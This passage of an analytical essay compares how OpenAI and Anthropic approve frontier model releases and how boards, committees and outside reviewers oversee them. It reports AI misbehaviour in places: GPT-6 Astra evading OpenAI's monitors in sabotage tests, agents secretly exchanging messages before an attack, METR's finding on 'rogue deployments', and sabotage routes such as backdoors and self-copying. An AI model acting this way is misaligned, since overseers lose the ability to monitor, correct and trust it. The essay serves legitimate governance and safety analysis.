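A more charitable explanation is that OpenAI wrote "may" because the Safety Advisory Group has to review some of the determinations in the November sentence but not others. The 2025 framework makes the group responsible for reviewing the reports for every deployment within its scope, including every frontier model that the company plans to release. The November sentence also covers decisions such as letting employees use a model that has just left training, and the older text covers only some of those. On this reading, releases still go to the group and only some internal steps are optional.

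This explanation seems plausible, but it depends on the old framework staying in force while the company rewrites it. OpenAI could remove the doubt by listing the determinations that always go to the group and requiring a model to stay at its current stage until the group answers.

### The route at Anthropic

Anthropic applies its approval procedure to the periodic Risk Report, so a single approval can cover several models. The company's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Other employees then review it for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. Anthropic will usually ask trusted outsiders for comments too.

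The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. Unless the marginal-risk rule requires their approval, the Board and the Trust learn of the decision afterwards, when the two executives must "promptly" send them the report and the internal criticism.

Sending the criticism along with the report is a good idea that other companies could adopt with very little effort. A finished report presents the argument that prevailed within the company. Directors who also receive the objections can check whether the executives answered them, and can ask management better questions without running any tests themselves. However, they receive all this after the decision, and Anthropic doesn't specify how many days "promptly" means.

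The policy requires two people to approve the report, which appears to give each of them a veto, but Anthropic does not explain what happens if they disagree. The Responsible Scaling Officer is a member of staff, so refusing may mean opposing the chief executive. The policy also does not give the Board or the Trust explicit power to reverse the decision once they hear about it. The Board presumably has that power anyway because it governs the company, but the safety policy does not specify when or how directors should use it.

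A model released between two reports goes through a shorter approval process. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving relevant development and deployment decisions. For models that employees began using between reports, the next Risk Report must explain how the company made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable given new information. Few companies promise to re-examine their own approvals in public. The review comes months after the decision, but it could show whether the shorter process is producing bad decisions.

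The two procedures compare as follows.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A new or changed deployment that might reach a threshold its existing safeguards don't address | A Risk Report every three to six months, with a separate analysis for some models in between |
| Who drafts | Not stated | Anthropic's own specialists |
| Who criticises | Safety Advisory Group | Other employees, and usually trusted outsiders |
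| Final decision-maker | Chief executive or a person the chief executive names | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Board's role | Its committee can review decisions and demand reports; the full Board can reverse them | Hears afterwards, with the Trust; both must approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Outsiders' role | Testing and expert advice if OpenAI wants them; no veto | Comments on the draft, and a formal review in some cases; no veto |
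| Not stated | How long before a launch the committee hears of it; whether it can delay a launch alone | What happens if the two executives disagree; whether the Board or Trust can reverse them |

OpenAI focuses more than Anthropic on individual launches and explicitly allows its Board to reverse executives' decisions. Anthropic's directors receive more complete documentation and must consent in one kind of case. OpenAI has no equivalent requirement. It may lower its safeguards without Board approval if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker ones and OpenAI meets several conditions, including a public acknowledgement.

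### How GPT-6 Astra reached its users

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, so it was the first real test of the strictest part of the framework. A model crosses the relevant threshold, which concerns hacking, if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

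OpenAI made its first announcement on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, it had concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended its monitoring to everything the model did as an agent, including in training and tests. OpenAI was right to act without proof, because waiting for it would have left Astra training under the weaker rules for several more weeks.

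It is less clear that OpenAI did everything its framework required. For a Critical model, the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI instead continued the work that met its new controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as slowing development, as the framework required, until the right safeguards were in place.

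One can defend this on the grounds that the company had not yet determined that Astra was Critical, or that the new controls may themselves have been the specified standard. But the 2025 framework's detailed examples of safeguards are for High models, and outsiders have no published Critical standard to compare the controls with.

The pause still stopped some work. In mid-August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that some Astra training and testing met the new standards, but a significant number of jobs were still waiting for more secure environments. OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was holding back its largest planned run. It restarted that run on 28 August.

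On 1 September, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, the company built a new test from 20 more recent ones in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. While taking this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In exercises led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser's sandbox and took full control of a hardened operating system.

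In the same post, OpenAI stated that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In tests that tried to trick the model into helping with hacking, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still got through, the company backed the model with automated filters and account checks. Only a small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking abilities at first. The company was still running a new round of simulated attacks on the safeguards when it announced that they were sufficient.

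Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to give a date for the wider release. The release came two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to during certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI argued that Astra was also less inclined to break rules, and that the evasion came mostly from tests that instructed it to evade. This argument is reasonable, but monitoring was one of the safeguards that justified the release, so somebody had to accept that it was less reliable than before.

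The company has not made public who accepted it. In all three posts the company writes "we" and never mentions the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive or the board's committee. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice president who oversees safety work, and Saachi Jain, who oversees safety at the company, explained the designation to reporters, but this does not show that either of them made the decision. If the company followed its written procedure, the group made a recommendation and the chief executive or a delegate decided. It would be a guess to say that the committee received a briefing or that any director considered a delay.

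NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that Sam Altman confirmed the US administration reviewed the Astra model before its release. The review was voluntary, and the White House has not published the framework for it, so it is hard to know whether an objection would have had any effect.

The order of events is also a problem. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. This was not a promise, but the reasoning was sound, because the company knew its rules for Critical models were thin. It then announced a rewrite, designated Astra as Critical two weeks later and released it two days after that, apparently with the rewrite unfinished. The people who judged Astra's safeguards therefore had to decide what "sufficient" meant for a Critical model when the product was already finished and its release depended on their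 answer.

### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September, OpenAI decided against releasing the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The news came a day before its annual developers' conference. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to a quote in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* cites a statement, taken from CNBC, in which Jain said the company had "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" for models it ships to users.

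Here, too, the reports attribute the decision to "OpenAI". The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended against the release, leadership may have decided on its own, or the committee may have used its power to delay. If the committee stopped the launch, the board's power works under commercial pressure. If the executives stopped it, the company showed good judgment in this case, but it is still unknown whether the directors could have stopped a chief executive who wanted to go ahead.

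The refusal is still better evidence than any number of approvals. A review that never stops anything would also approve every release, but OpenAI's review stopped one in September 2026. Refusing was probably less of a sacrifice than it looks, because customers already had GPT-6 Astra and the company had added two other GPT-6 models the week before. A refusal would be stronger evidence if the company had nothing else to sell, or if a rival had just overtaken it.

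It is also uncertain whether the decision is final. The September reports describe a decision not to release the model, but in November OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding models back "when we need more time to meet our safety standards". If OpenAI considers releasing a revised version, someone will have to decide whether it meets the standard. Outsiders could judge that decision far better if the company published a few lines with it on who recommended the release, who approved it, and whether the committee heard about it beforehand.

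### The GPT-4 test in India

Even when a company requires approval, a test may go ahead without it, as an older case shows. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor and partner at the time, had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, a review panel rather than a board of directors, to review new uses of OpenAI's most capable models. In June 2024 the New York Times reported that in 2022 Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the panel's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4. It later acknowledged that an early version of the model had supplied some of the results, and that the panel had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later.

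The test was small, and one case can't show how often companies skip their own reviews. But it does show a weakness that rewording the rule would not fix. Microsoft already had the model and the users, and could connect them without the panel. The rule required approval, but nothing stopped a trial from starting when a team forgot to get it or decided that a small trial didn't count.

Approving a test after it has run is a poor substitute for reviewing it in advance. Once the test has finished without an obvious disaster, a reviewer who refuses approval achieves little beyond embarrassing colleagues. The panel might have reached the same verdict beforehand, but it might also have asked for a smaller trial or better monitoring.

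A company can make such a rule harder to bypass by tying approval to a step the launch requires. For example, the system that serves a model to users could be built not to load it until the reviewers have recorded their approval, and the company could send the model's weights to a partner only once that approval is on file. OpenAI took a step in this direction with Astra when it introduced a "blocking" alignment evaluation that a model must go through before employees may use it.

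Technical locks don't help when the rules allow the bypass, and OpenAI's rules let leadership decide without the Safety Advisory Group. That clause may be justified, because an emergency can require a decision before the group can meet, and a group that never reaches a conclusion shouldn't be able to block a release forever. OpenAI could keep the clause but discourage its use by requiring an executive who skips the group to notify the Safety and Security Committee before the launch and give the reason in writing.

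## Giving the board the information and the power to refuse

Before a board can refuse a launch, some of its members have to understand the evidence and have time to study it. They need to get at least some of their information through a channel the executives don't control, and be able to disagree with those executives without risking their own jobs or money. If they do refuse, they have to be able to stay on the board and keep the refusal in force despite any backlash.

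A committee that lacks any one of these can end up approving a bad launch. In the hypothetical virus case, a committee with a month to spare but nobody who can tell a good filter from a bad one will probably approve the launch. OpenAI and Anthropic have each created an unusual body that is supposed to do better.

### Who sits on OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee was originally much closer to management. When OpenAI (2024) announced it that May, its members were five senior employees and four directors, including Altman, the chief executive. It could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman was therefore helping to advise the board on whether his own company was careful enough. That September, OpenAI replaced the original committee with an independent one made up of four directors, not including Altman. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism,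 asked why he had left the committee, a spokesperson declined to comment.

The chair, Zico Kolter, heads Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department and, according to OpenAI, works mostly on AI safety and model robustness. Paul Nakasone is a retired US Army general whom OpenAI (2024) recruited for his knowledge of cybersecurity. Nicole Seligman was Sony's general counsel, and Adam D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, added Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021.

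At least two of these five can read a test report and notice what is missing, and Nakasone can probably do the same for reports on hacking. None is a biologist, although biological and chemical weapons are one of the three risk areas in OpenAI's framework.

Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI systems to an acceptable level. He asked the public to judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. Having published these views, he will find it awkward to approve a launch without careful review, but he is only one member of the committee.

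### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public mission. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions. Both the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out the conditions for the committee:

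- It belongs to the Foundation, not the company.
- It can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend all its board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

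These conditions answer a question that OpenAI's own documents left open, because they give the power to stop a release to the committee itself.

California went further and required a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This could mean that a release must wait for the committee's consent. But the California Attorney General also describes the right as consistent with practice before the restructuring, and in 2024 OpenAI had described only an authority to delay. The contract would show whether the committee's consent is required or whether it can only delay a release. OpenAI had to give the attorney general a copy but has not published it. The company also has not explained which actions count as relating to safety and security, so it is unclear whether the right covers tests and internal deployment.

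The Foundation must notify the attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority. The memorandum requires at least 21 days' notice of a change in the company's control or mission, but it sets no minimum notice period for changes to the committee's powers.

The overlap between the two boards is a bigger weakness. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Our structure* listed eight Foundation directors, all of whom except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY had joined both boards. Christiano then joined only the Foundation's board. If nobody has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also direct the company. The Foundation can dismiss the company's directors at any time, but those nine would be deciding whether to dismiss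 themselves or one another.

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance", and two boards with no shared members could spend months arguing. But D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman have to ignore shareholders when they sit on the committee and consider them when the company's board discusses revenue. The attorneys general required annual training on these separate duties, which the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide. Training can explain the duties, but the directors will still know what a six-week delay would cost the company.

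The attorneys general also wanted a second director, besides the chair, to be serving only on the Foundation's board within a year. Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's version of this requirement. California's version refers to "at least one current" director, which might mean that someone already on the Foundation's board in 2025 had to leave the company's board. A newcomer like Christiano arguably serves the purpose better, since he has never been responsible for the company's revenue.

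The Foundation also has a financial reason to want the company's products on sale, because most of its wealth is in the company. It received a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not respond to a request for details of how it would protect the Foundation's independence.

Not For Private Gain, a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, called the result a substantial improvement on the company's first proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025). The group is now more worried, and its September 2026 update points out that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

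### What the committee gets to hear

The best public evidence that the committee's power works is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that on many other occasions its requests for more data before a "final review" had held up a model. He said nobody had pushed back. The testimony suggests that releases normally wait for the committee, and that it can get more time by asking questions. But it is not public which models the committee delayed or for how long, so the two requests may have had little effect on the company.

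The committee's members all work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same trial that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a grantmaking organisation. The company must provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision on what is reasonable. However, employees the company provided would still depend on it for promotion.

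OpenAI staff saw warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but it is not publicly known whether any director heard about them. In May, staff noticed that supposedly separate agents were exchanging messages. On 27 June, they linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it was not required. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed the tests three days later. The attack came that weekend. OpenAI later announced that the committee would oversee the investigation. Kolter's right to information might not have helped him learn of the warnings, because it mainly covers what the company's directors receive, and the executives may have told neither board.

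### The dispute over the Preparedness team

Directors also depend on whoever compiles the test results. It is disputed whether OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed protections against them. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had dissolved the team at the end of July and that senior people in existing teams had taken over biology, hacking and other subjects. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company called this streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

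An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said the leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Constantin added the denial a day after publication and admitted her outlet should have asked for comment first.

Both sides describe separate leaders for separate risks, but they disagree about whether those leaders still form a team. Constantin's original article argues that no single team now has an overall view of the risks, while OpenAI says Jain has one. The change may be older than the dispute. In April 2025, a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams already shared the preparedness work, with the Safety Advisory Group in charge of governance.

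The committee could usefully ask who would notice a danger that falls between two subjects, such as a model that finds a security flaw in a laboratory's equipment and also knows what to do with the equipment. A former employee told Obsolete that safety information was so "siloed" that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. If Jain is the only person who combines the results, directors should also hear from the subject leaders. Otherwise, everything they learn about catastrophic risk depends on one executive's summary.

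### Why three reviewers may be little better than one

Suppose three reviewers examine a model one after another, and each misses 20% of dangers. If they work independently, all three will miss the same danger only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time.

Suppose the second and third reviewers see only the first one's report. They can't find a danger in test results they never receive, but they sometimes notice a gap in the argument. If each misses 80% of the dangers that got past everyone before them, all three reviewers together miss 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8% of dangers. That is sixteen times the share they would miss if each reviewer missed only 20%.

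| Arrangement | Dangers missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| First reviewer alone | 200 |
| Three reviewers, the later two relying on the first one's report | 128 |
| The same, but the third runs independent tests | 32 |
| Three independent reviewers | 8 |

In the second row, tripling the number of reviewers removes little more than a third of the misses. Giving one of the later reviewers direct access to the model removes three-quarters of the remaining misses. Real reviewers would do worse than the last row, because some dangers are hard for everybody to find. An executive, an advisory group and a board committee that all read the same report are close to the second row, so a company that counts them as three layers of protection is overestimating its protection.

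### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Trust is further from the product than OpenAI's committee. Its trustees are not directors and have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of stock that lets them elect directors, and Anthropic designed their share of the board to grow in stages. By July 2026 the directors they had chosen made up a majority, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026). They include Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the data company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. The Trust was slow to reach a majority, and by the end of 2024 it had chosen only Kreps.

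Christiano was also the only AI researcher among the Trust's first five trustees. The others were Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl, Jason Matheny and Zach Robinson, who ran health charities, a research institute and a group of philanthropic projects. Christiano left in 2024. Trustees appointed since then include Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. People with these backgrounds are well suited to choosing directors, but less obviously suited to judging the technical comparison with rivals' models in a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk.

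The Trust is more independent of management than a typical board because the trustees elect their own successors after consulting the company. Yoshino and Lemos count the trustees' one-year terms as a weakness. This would be a serious weakness if Anthropic decided who stayed, but the other trustees vote on reappointment. The main risk is therefore that a trustee who disagrees with the rest of the Trust won't be reappointed.

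The Trust's powers are less secure. Anthropic explained in 2023 that most changes to the Trust need the trustees' agreement, but that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust and its powers without it. The required majority rises as the Trust gains seats. Yoshino and Lemos object that the governing agreement is secret and that outsiders barely understand this override. Without the percentage and a list of who holds the votes, outsiders can't tell whether overriding the trustees would take nearly every investor or just a few large ones.

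Unlike OpenAI's directors, the directors whom the Trust elects don't have to leave profit out of safety decisions. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the mission against profit, but Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told Time magazine in 2024 that they still have obligations to shareholders. The Trust's main remedy for a bad launch is to replace directors, which is likely to take longer than the launch.

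### November 2023

OpenAI's board used the strongest power a board has when it dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, and it did not go well. Four of the six directors made the decision: D'Angelo, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. They announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, but gave no examples. The board's legal position was exceptionally strong at the time because it controlled the whole enterprise and investors had no vote.

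Within three days, Microsoft offered Altman a job. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow him there unless the directors resigned and brought him back. On 21 November, OpenAI announced Altman's return under a new board of Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Of the directors who dismissed him, only D'Angelo still has a seat, as Inside Philanthropy notes.

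The participants still disagree about why it happened. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner accused Altman of withholding information for years and sometimes lying to the board. She said the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal reported one such case in 2025. Altman had told the board that the joint review panel with Microsoft had approved three features of GPT-4. When Toner asked for the documents, she found that the panel had approved only one.

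Altman rejected Toner's recollection of events. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings. The lawyers concluded that the old board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. They found that the directors had been entitled to dismiss him but that his conduct had not required it. Taylor and Summers later wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming.

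These accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Toner's main complaint was that directors could not rely on what Altman told them. A board in that position can't judge whether a product is safe, even if no particular product worries it. But OpenAI never released WilmerHale's full report, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers dealt with her examples.

People also disagree about why the directors lost. Some think no board could have won. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Microsoft already had access to the technology and was willing to hire everyone. Others think the directors had a power they could use but used it badly. WilmerHale criticised them for acting in haste, without warning important stakeholders or letting Altman respond. Sutskever testified in 2025 that the process was rushed and the board inexperienced.

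Both explanations are probably needed. The directors asked hundreds of people to put their savings at risk for a reason they wouldn't explain, and a proper explanation might have kept some of the staff on their side. But Toner said they had kept quiet beforehand because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out, and a future board may have the same fear. A better explanation probably would not have been enough anyway, because a rich partner was offering jobs to everyone.

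Although the directors lost, Altman agreed to the investigation and initially returned without his board seat, which he regained in March 2024. The directors gave way because the company was about to lose almost all its employees, not because a court or shareholder had overruled them.

Delaying a model is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, and few people would resign over a six-week wait. This fits Kolter's experience of no pushback. But if a chief executive ignored the committee's order, the board would have to go to court or threaten to dismiss him, and that threat has been weaker since 2023. A board can prepare by agreeing who would run the company in the meantime and what the directors would tell staff on the first morning.

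### Internal audit and staff reports

Sutskever also testified that he had sent the other directors a memo of about fifty pages, much of it based on screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. This gave the directors information that had not passed through Altman, but it came secretly from two of his colleagues, and the directors had nobody independent to check it.

An internal audit team could do that work. Its members check whether the company follows its own rules, and they report to the board instead of to the managers they check. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Jonas Schuett argues that such a team would give directors a more accurate view of the risks and give whistleblowers someone to contact. In the virus case, auditors would check who had edited the report to the committee and whether it mentioned both breaches of the filter. They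 would not need to repeat the tests.

Schuett acknowledges that audit slows work down and that senior managers can capture the auditors. The board can reduce the risk of capture by hiring the head of audit, setting that person's pay and reserving the right to dismiss them. It is harder to find people who can read the logs of an AI evaluation and are willing to spend their careers checking other people's work.

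Staff reporting channels are a less expensive way to inform the board. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, employees could report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promised to investigate reports and protect employees from retaliation. If a report concerned the officer's conduct, it could go to one or more directors. Otherwise, the officer told the Board about substantial cases and general trends in regular updates.

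This arrangement deals with the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves another. The officer and the chief executive approve Risk Reports together, so an employee who thinks the chief executive has broken the policy must report it to someone who may have signed the same document. Anthropic could fix this by sending a copy of every employee report to a non-executive director. California's Senate Bill 53 partly does this by requiring large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel and to share the resulting reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Quarterly sharing is frequent enough to reveal a pattern but far too slow to affect a launch like Astra's.

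A reporting channel also works only if employees know what the company has promised. The former OpenAI employee who could not tell what the rules were would have had trouble reporting a breach. Sharing the conditions of each approval with employees would help more than adding another hotline.

### A body the company cannot overrule

Meta's Oversight Board is an outside body that reviews decisions about posts on Meta's platforms. Meta has to follow the Board's rulings on whether a post stays up or comes down. Yoshino and Lemos, both members of the Board, report that it has made more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. They want AI companies to create similar bodies that have irrevocable funding and publish their reasons, with members who serve fixed terms and can be removed only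 for cause.

As members, they have some interest in recommending the model, but their list addresses real weaknesses. Irrevocable funding would protect reviewers from a company that dislikes their answers, and publishing reasons would give outsiders far more information than they have about Kolter's two delays. Some reasons would have to stay secret, because an opinion explaining how a filter fails would help people get past it.

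The larger difficulty is that the company chooses what such a body can decide. Meta must follow its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts but only has to consider the Board's advice on policy. In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the Board later criticised it for making the changes hastily. An AI company could copy this arrangement by letting outsiders rule on individual refusals or banned accounts while its executives still decided every release.

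A binding body would therefore need power over at least some releases, and its members would need the technical knowledge and access that OpenAI's committee still doesn't have enough of. A company could start by giving the body power over decisions to publish a model's weights. These decisions are rare and can't be reversed, and they can usually wait a few weeks for a second opinion.

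## Commissioning an outside review

The outside reviewers that Anthropic and OpenAI use today test a model or read the company's evidence, tell the company what they think is wrong, and often publish some of their findings. They can't stop a release, and the company's executives decide what to do about the findings. The value of such a review depends largely on the terms the company agrees to before the reviewer starts.

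### What to review

A reviewer can check a model, the argument that the model is safe, or whether staff followed the company's procedure. In the hypothetical virus case, someone checking the model would try to get past the filter. Someone checking the argument would ask whether two breaches in a month are consistent with the chief executive's case for launching. Someone checking procedure would find out whether the safety committee received the report on time, a check the launch could easily pass even if it were a terrible idea.

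OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups looked at hacking, deception, laboratory planning and the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI has also asked outsiders to check its methods. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, it retrained the model as an attacker might, to see whether it would become dangerous. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, which went to the researchers and the Safety Advisory Group.

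Anthropic mostly asks outsiders to read its Risk Reports and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions. This is cheaper than repeating the tests, but the reviewer starts from the company's own account of what could go wrong. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) began from METR's own questions instead. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see unpublished evidence. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to stop.

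Anthropic promises to commission a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it kept the main procedural commitments in its safety policy. The reviewer could find that the Board received a report two months late, or that only 150 employees saw the full text when the policy requires 200, but would not assess whether the report was right. Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the findings, and its conflict-of-interest rules, written for reviewers of Risk Reports, don't clearly apply to this review. Both gaps would be easy to close, since a finding about missed deadlines would reveal little confidential information.

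### When Anthropic has to ask

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model has crossed the current threshold for automated research. A report is significantly redacted if the deletions prevent readers of the public version from judging whether they agree with its conclusions.

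The duty is narrow because both conditions must hold. A model that could help a science graduate make a biological weapon would not trigger it unless the model had also crossed the research threshold. A highly capable model would not trigger it either if its report were published in full, presumably because anyone could then criticise the report without being commissioned to do so.

That reasoning works only if the report contains the evidence. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 report, it found no specific redactions to comment on, but the section relied heavily on material that Anthropic had never put in the report, including an internal survey. Anthropic defines "significantly redacted" by what the redactions omit, so on a literal reading, a company could avoid the duty by leaving sensitive evidence out of the draft instead of deleting it later. Anthropic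 could fix this by counting any unpublished evidence that a main conclusion depends on as redacted.

Williams and Freund criticised the narrow conditions soon after the policy came out, writing that Anthropic would in effect be "grading its own homework". In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand a review of all or part of any Risk Report, even if neither condition is met. The company must also brief the trustees regularly on its tests and safeguards, which should help them judge when to ask for one. The review can be private, so the public may never hear of it.

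Anthropic has also commissioned reviews that its policy didn't require. It sent the reports on Claude Opus 4.6 to METR even though it had concluded that the model was well short of the research threshold. This is to its credit, but a company can stop voluntary reviews when they become uncomfortable.

### Choosing and paying the reviewer

The Trust must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, so the trustees can reject one who seems too friendly to the company. But Anthropic still draws up the list of candidates.

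The reviewers must know how to test for dangerous abilities, and in particular how such tests can give misleading results. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and anyone above them in the organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people can be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone at Anthropic. The rule includes housemates because AI safety researchers are a small group and many of them know each other socially.

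Reviewers must also have reasons to be candid. Anthropic's example of an unsuitable team is one whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. The word "entirely" makes this a weak test, because a firm that earned 90% of its income from AI developers would pass it. The rules don't mention former employees or reviewers who hope to work at Anthropic, and the policy doesn't specify who pays for a review. According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI compensates its assessors with money or subsidised computing and doesn't tie payment to the results.

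A company that wants a fully independent reviewer may struggle to find one. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own industry body, reported that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and that the lack of technical standards leads to inconsistent work. METR alone published five reviews of Anthropic's risk documents in just over a year, from its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) to its review, published on 5 November, of part of the August 2026 report. Financial audit has a similar problem, but its handful of large firms have thousands of clients, while METR has perhaps four major ones.

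### A review that ends after the decision

Suppose that, under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report on 1 March and send it to the Board and the Trust on 3 March. The outside reviewers must receive it within a week, by 10 March. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, by 9 April. Their comments can arrive 37 days after the Board received the report and 39 days after the executives approved it. The gap could be longer, because Anthropic only has to send the report to the Board "promptly" and can only ask the reviewers to finish on time.

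OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model. A review that began at the warning and followed Anthropic's timetable would still have been under way at the release.

The delay matters most when a report relies heavily on marginal risk, because then the Board and the Trust must approve it. The policy doesn't require them to wait for the reviewers, so they could approve it on 4 March, more than a month before an outsider points out that the comparison with rivals is wrong. Anthropic says it will try to work towards finishing the outside review before the Board and the Trust do theirs, and that it may require this later. It could require this now for marginal-risk cases, which should be rare and are when directors most need a second opinion.

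Actual reviews have sometimes taken longer. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that Anthropic published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 late on 10 February 2026. METR began its official review the next day and published it on 12 March. Its review of the research section of the February Risk Report took nine weeks, from 6 March to 8 May. The next Risk Report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR published its two reviews of that report 67 and 83 days later. When the second appeared, the evidence was almost four months old and Anthropic's next report could have been nearly due.

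### What METR found in the sabotage report

Anthropic's sabotage report covered eight ways Opus 4.6 might act on its own to make a later catastrophe more likely, such as planting a back door in code, poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself outside the company. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

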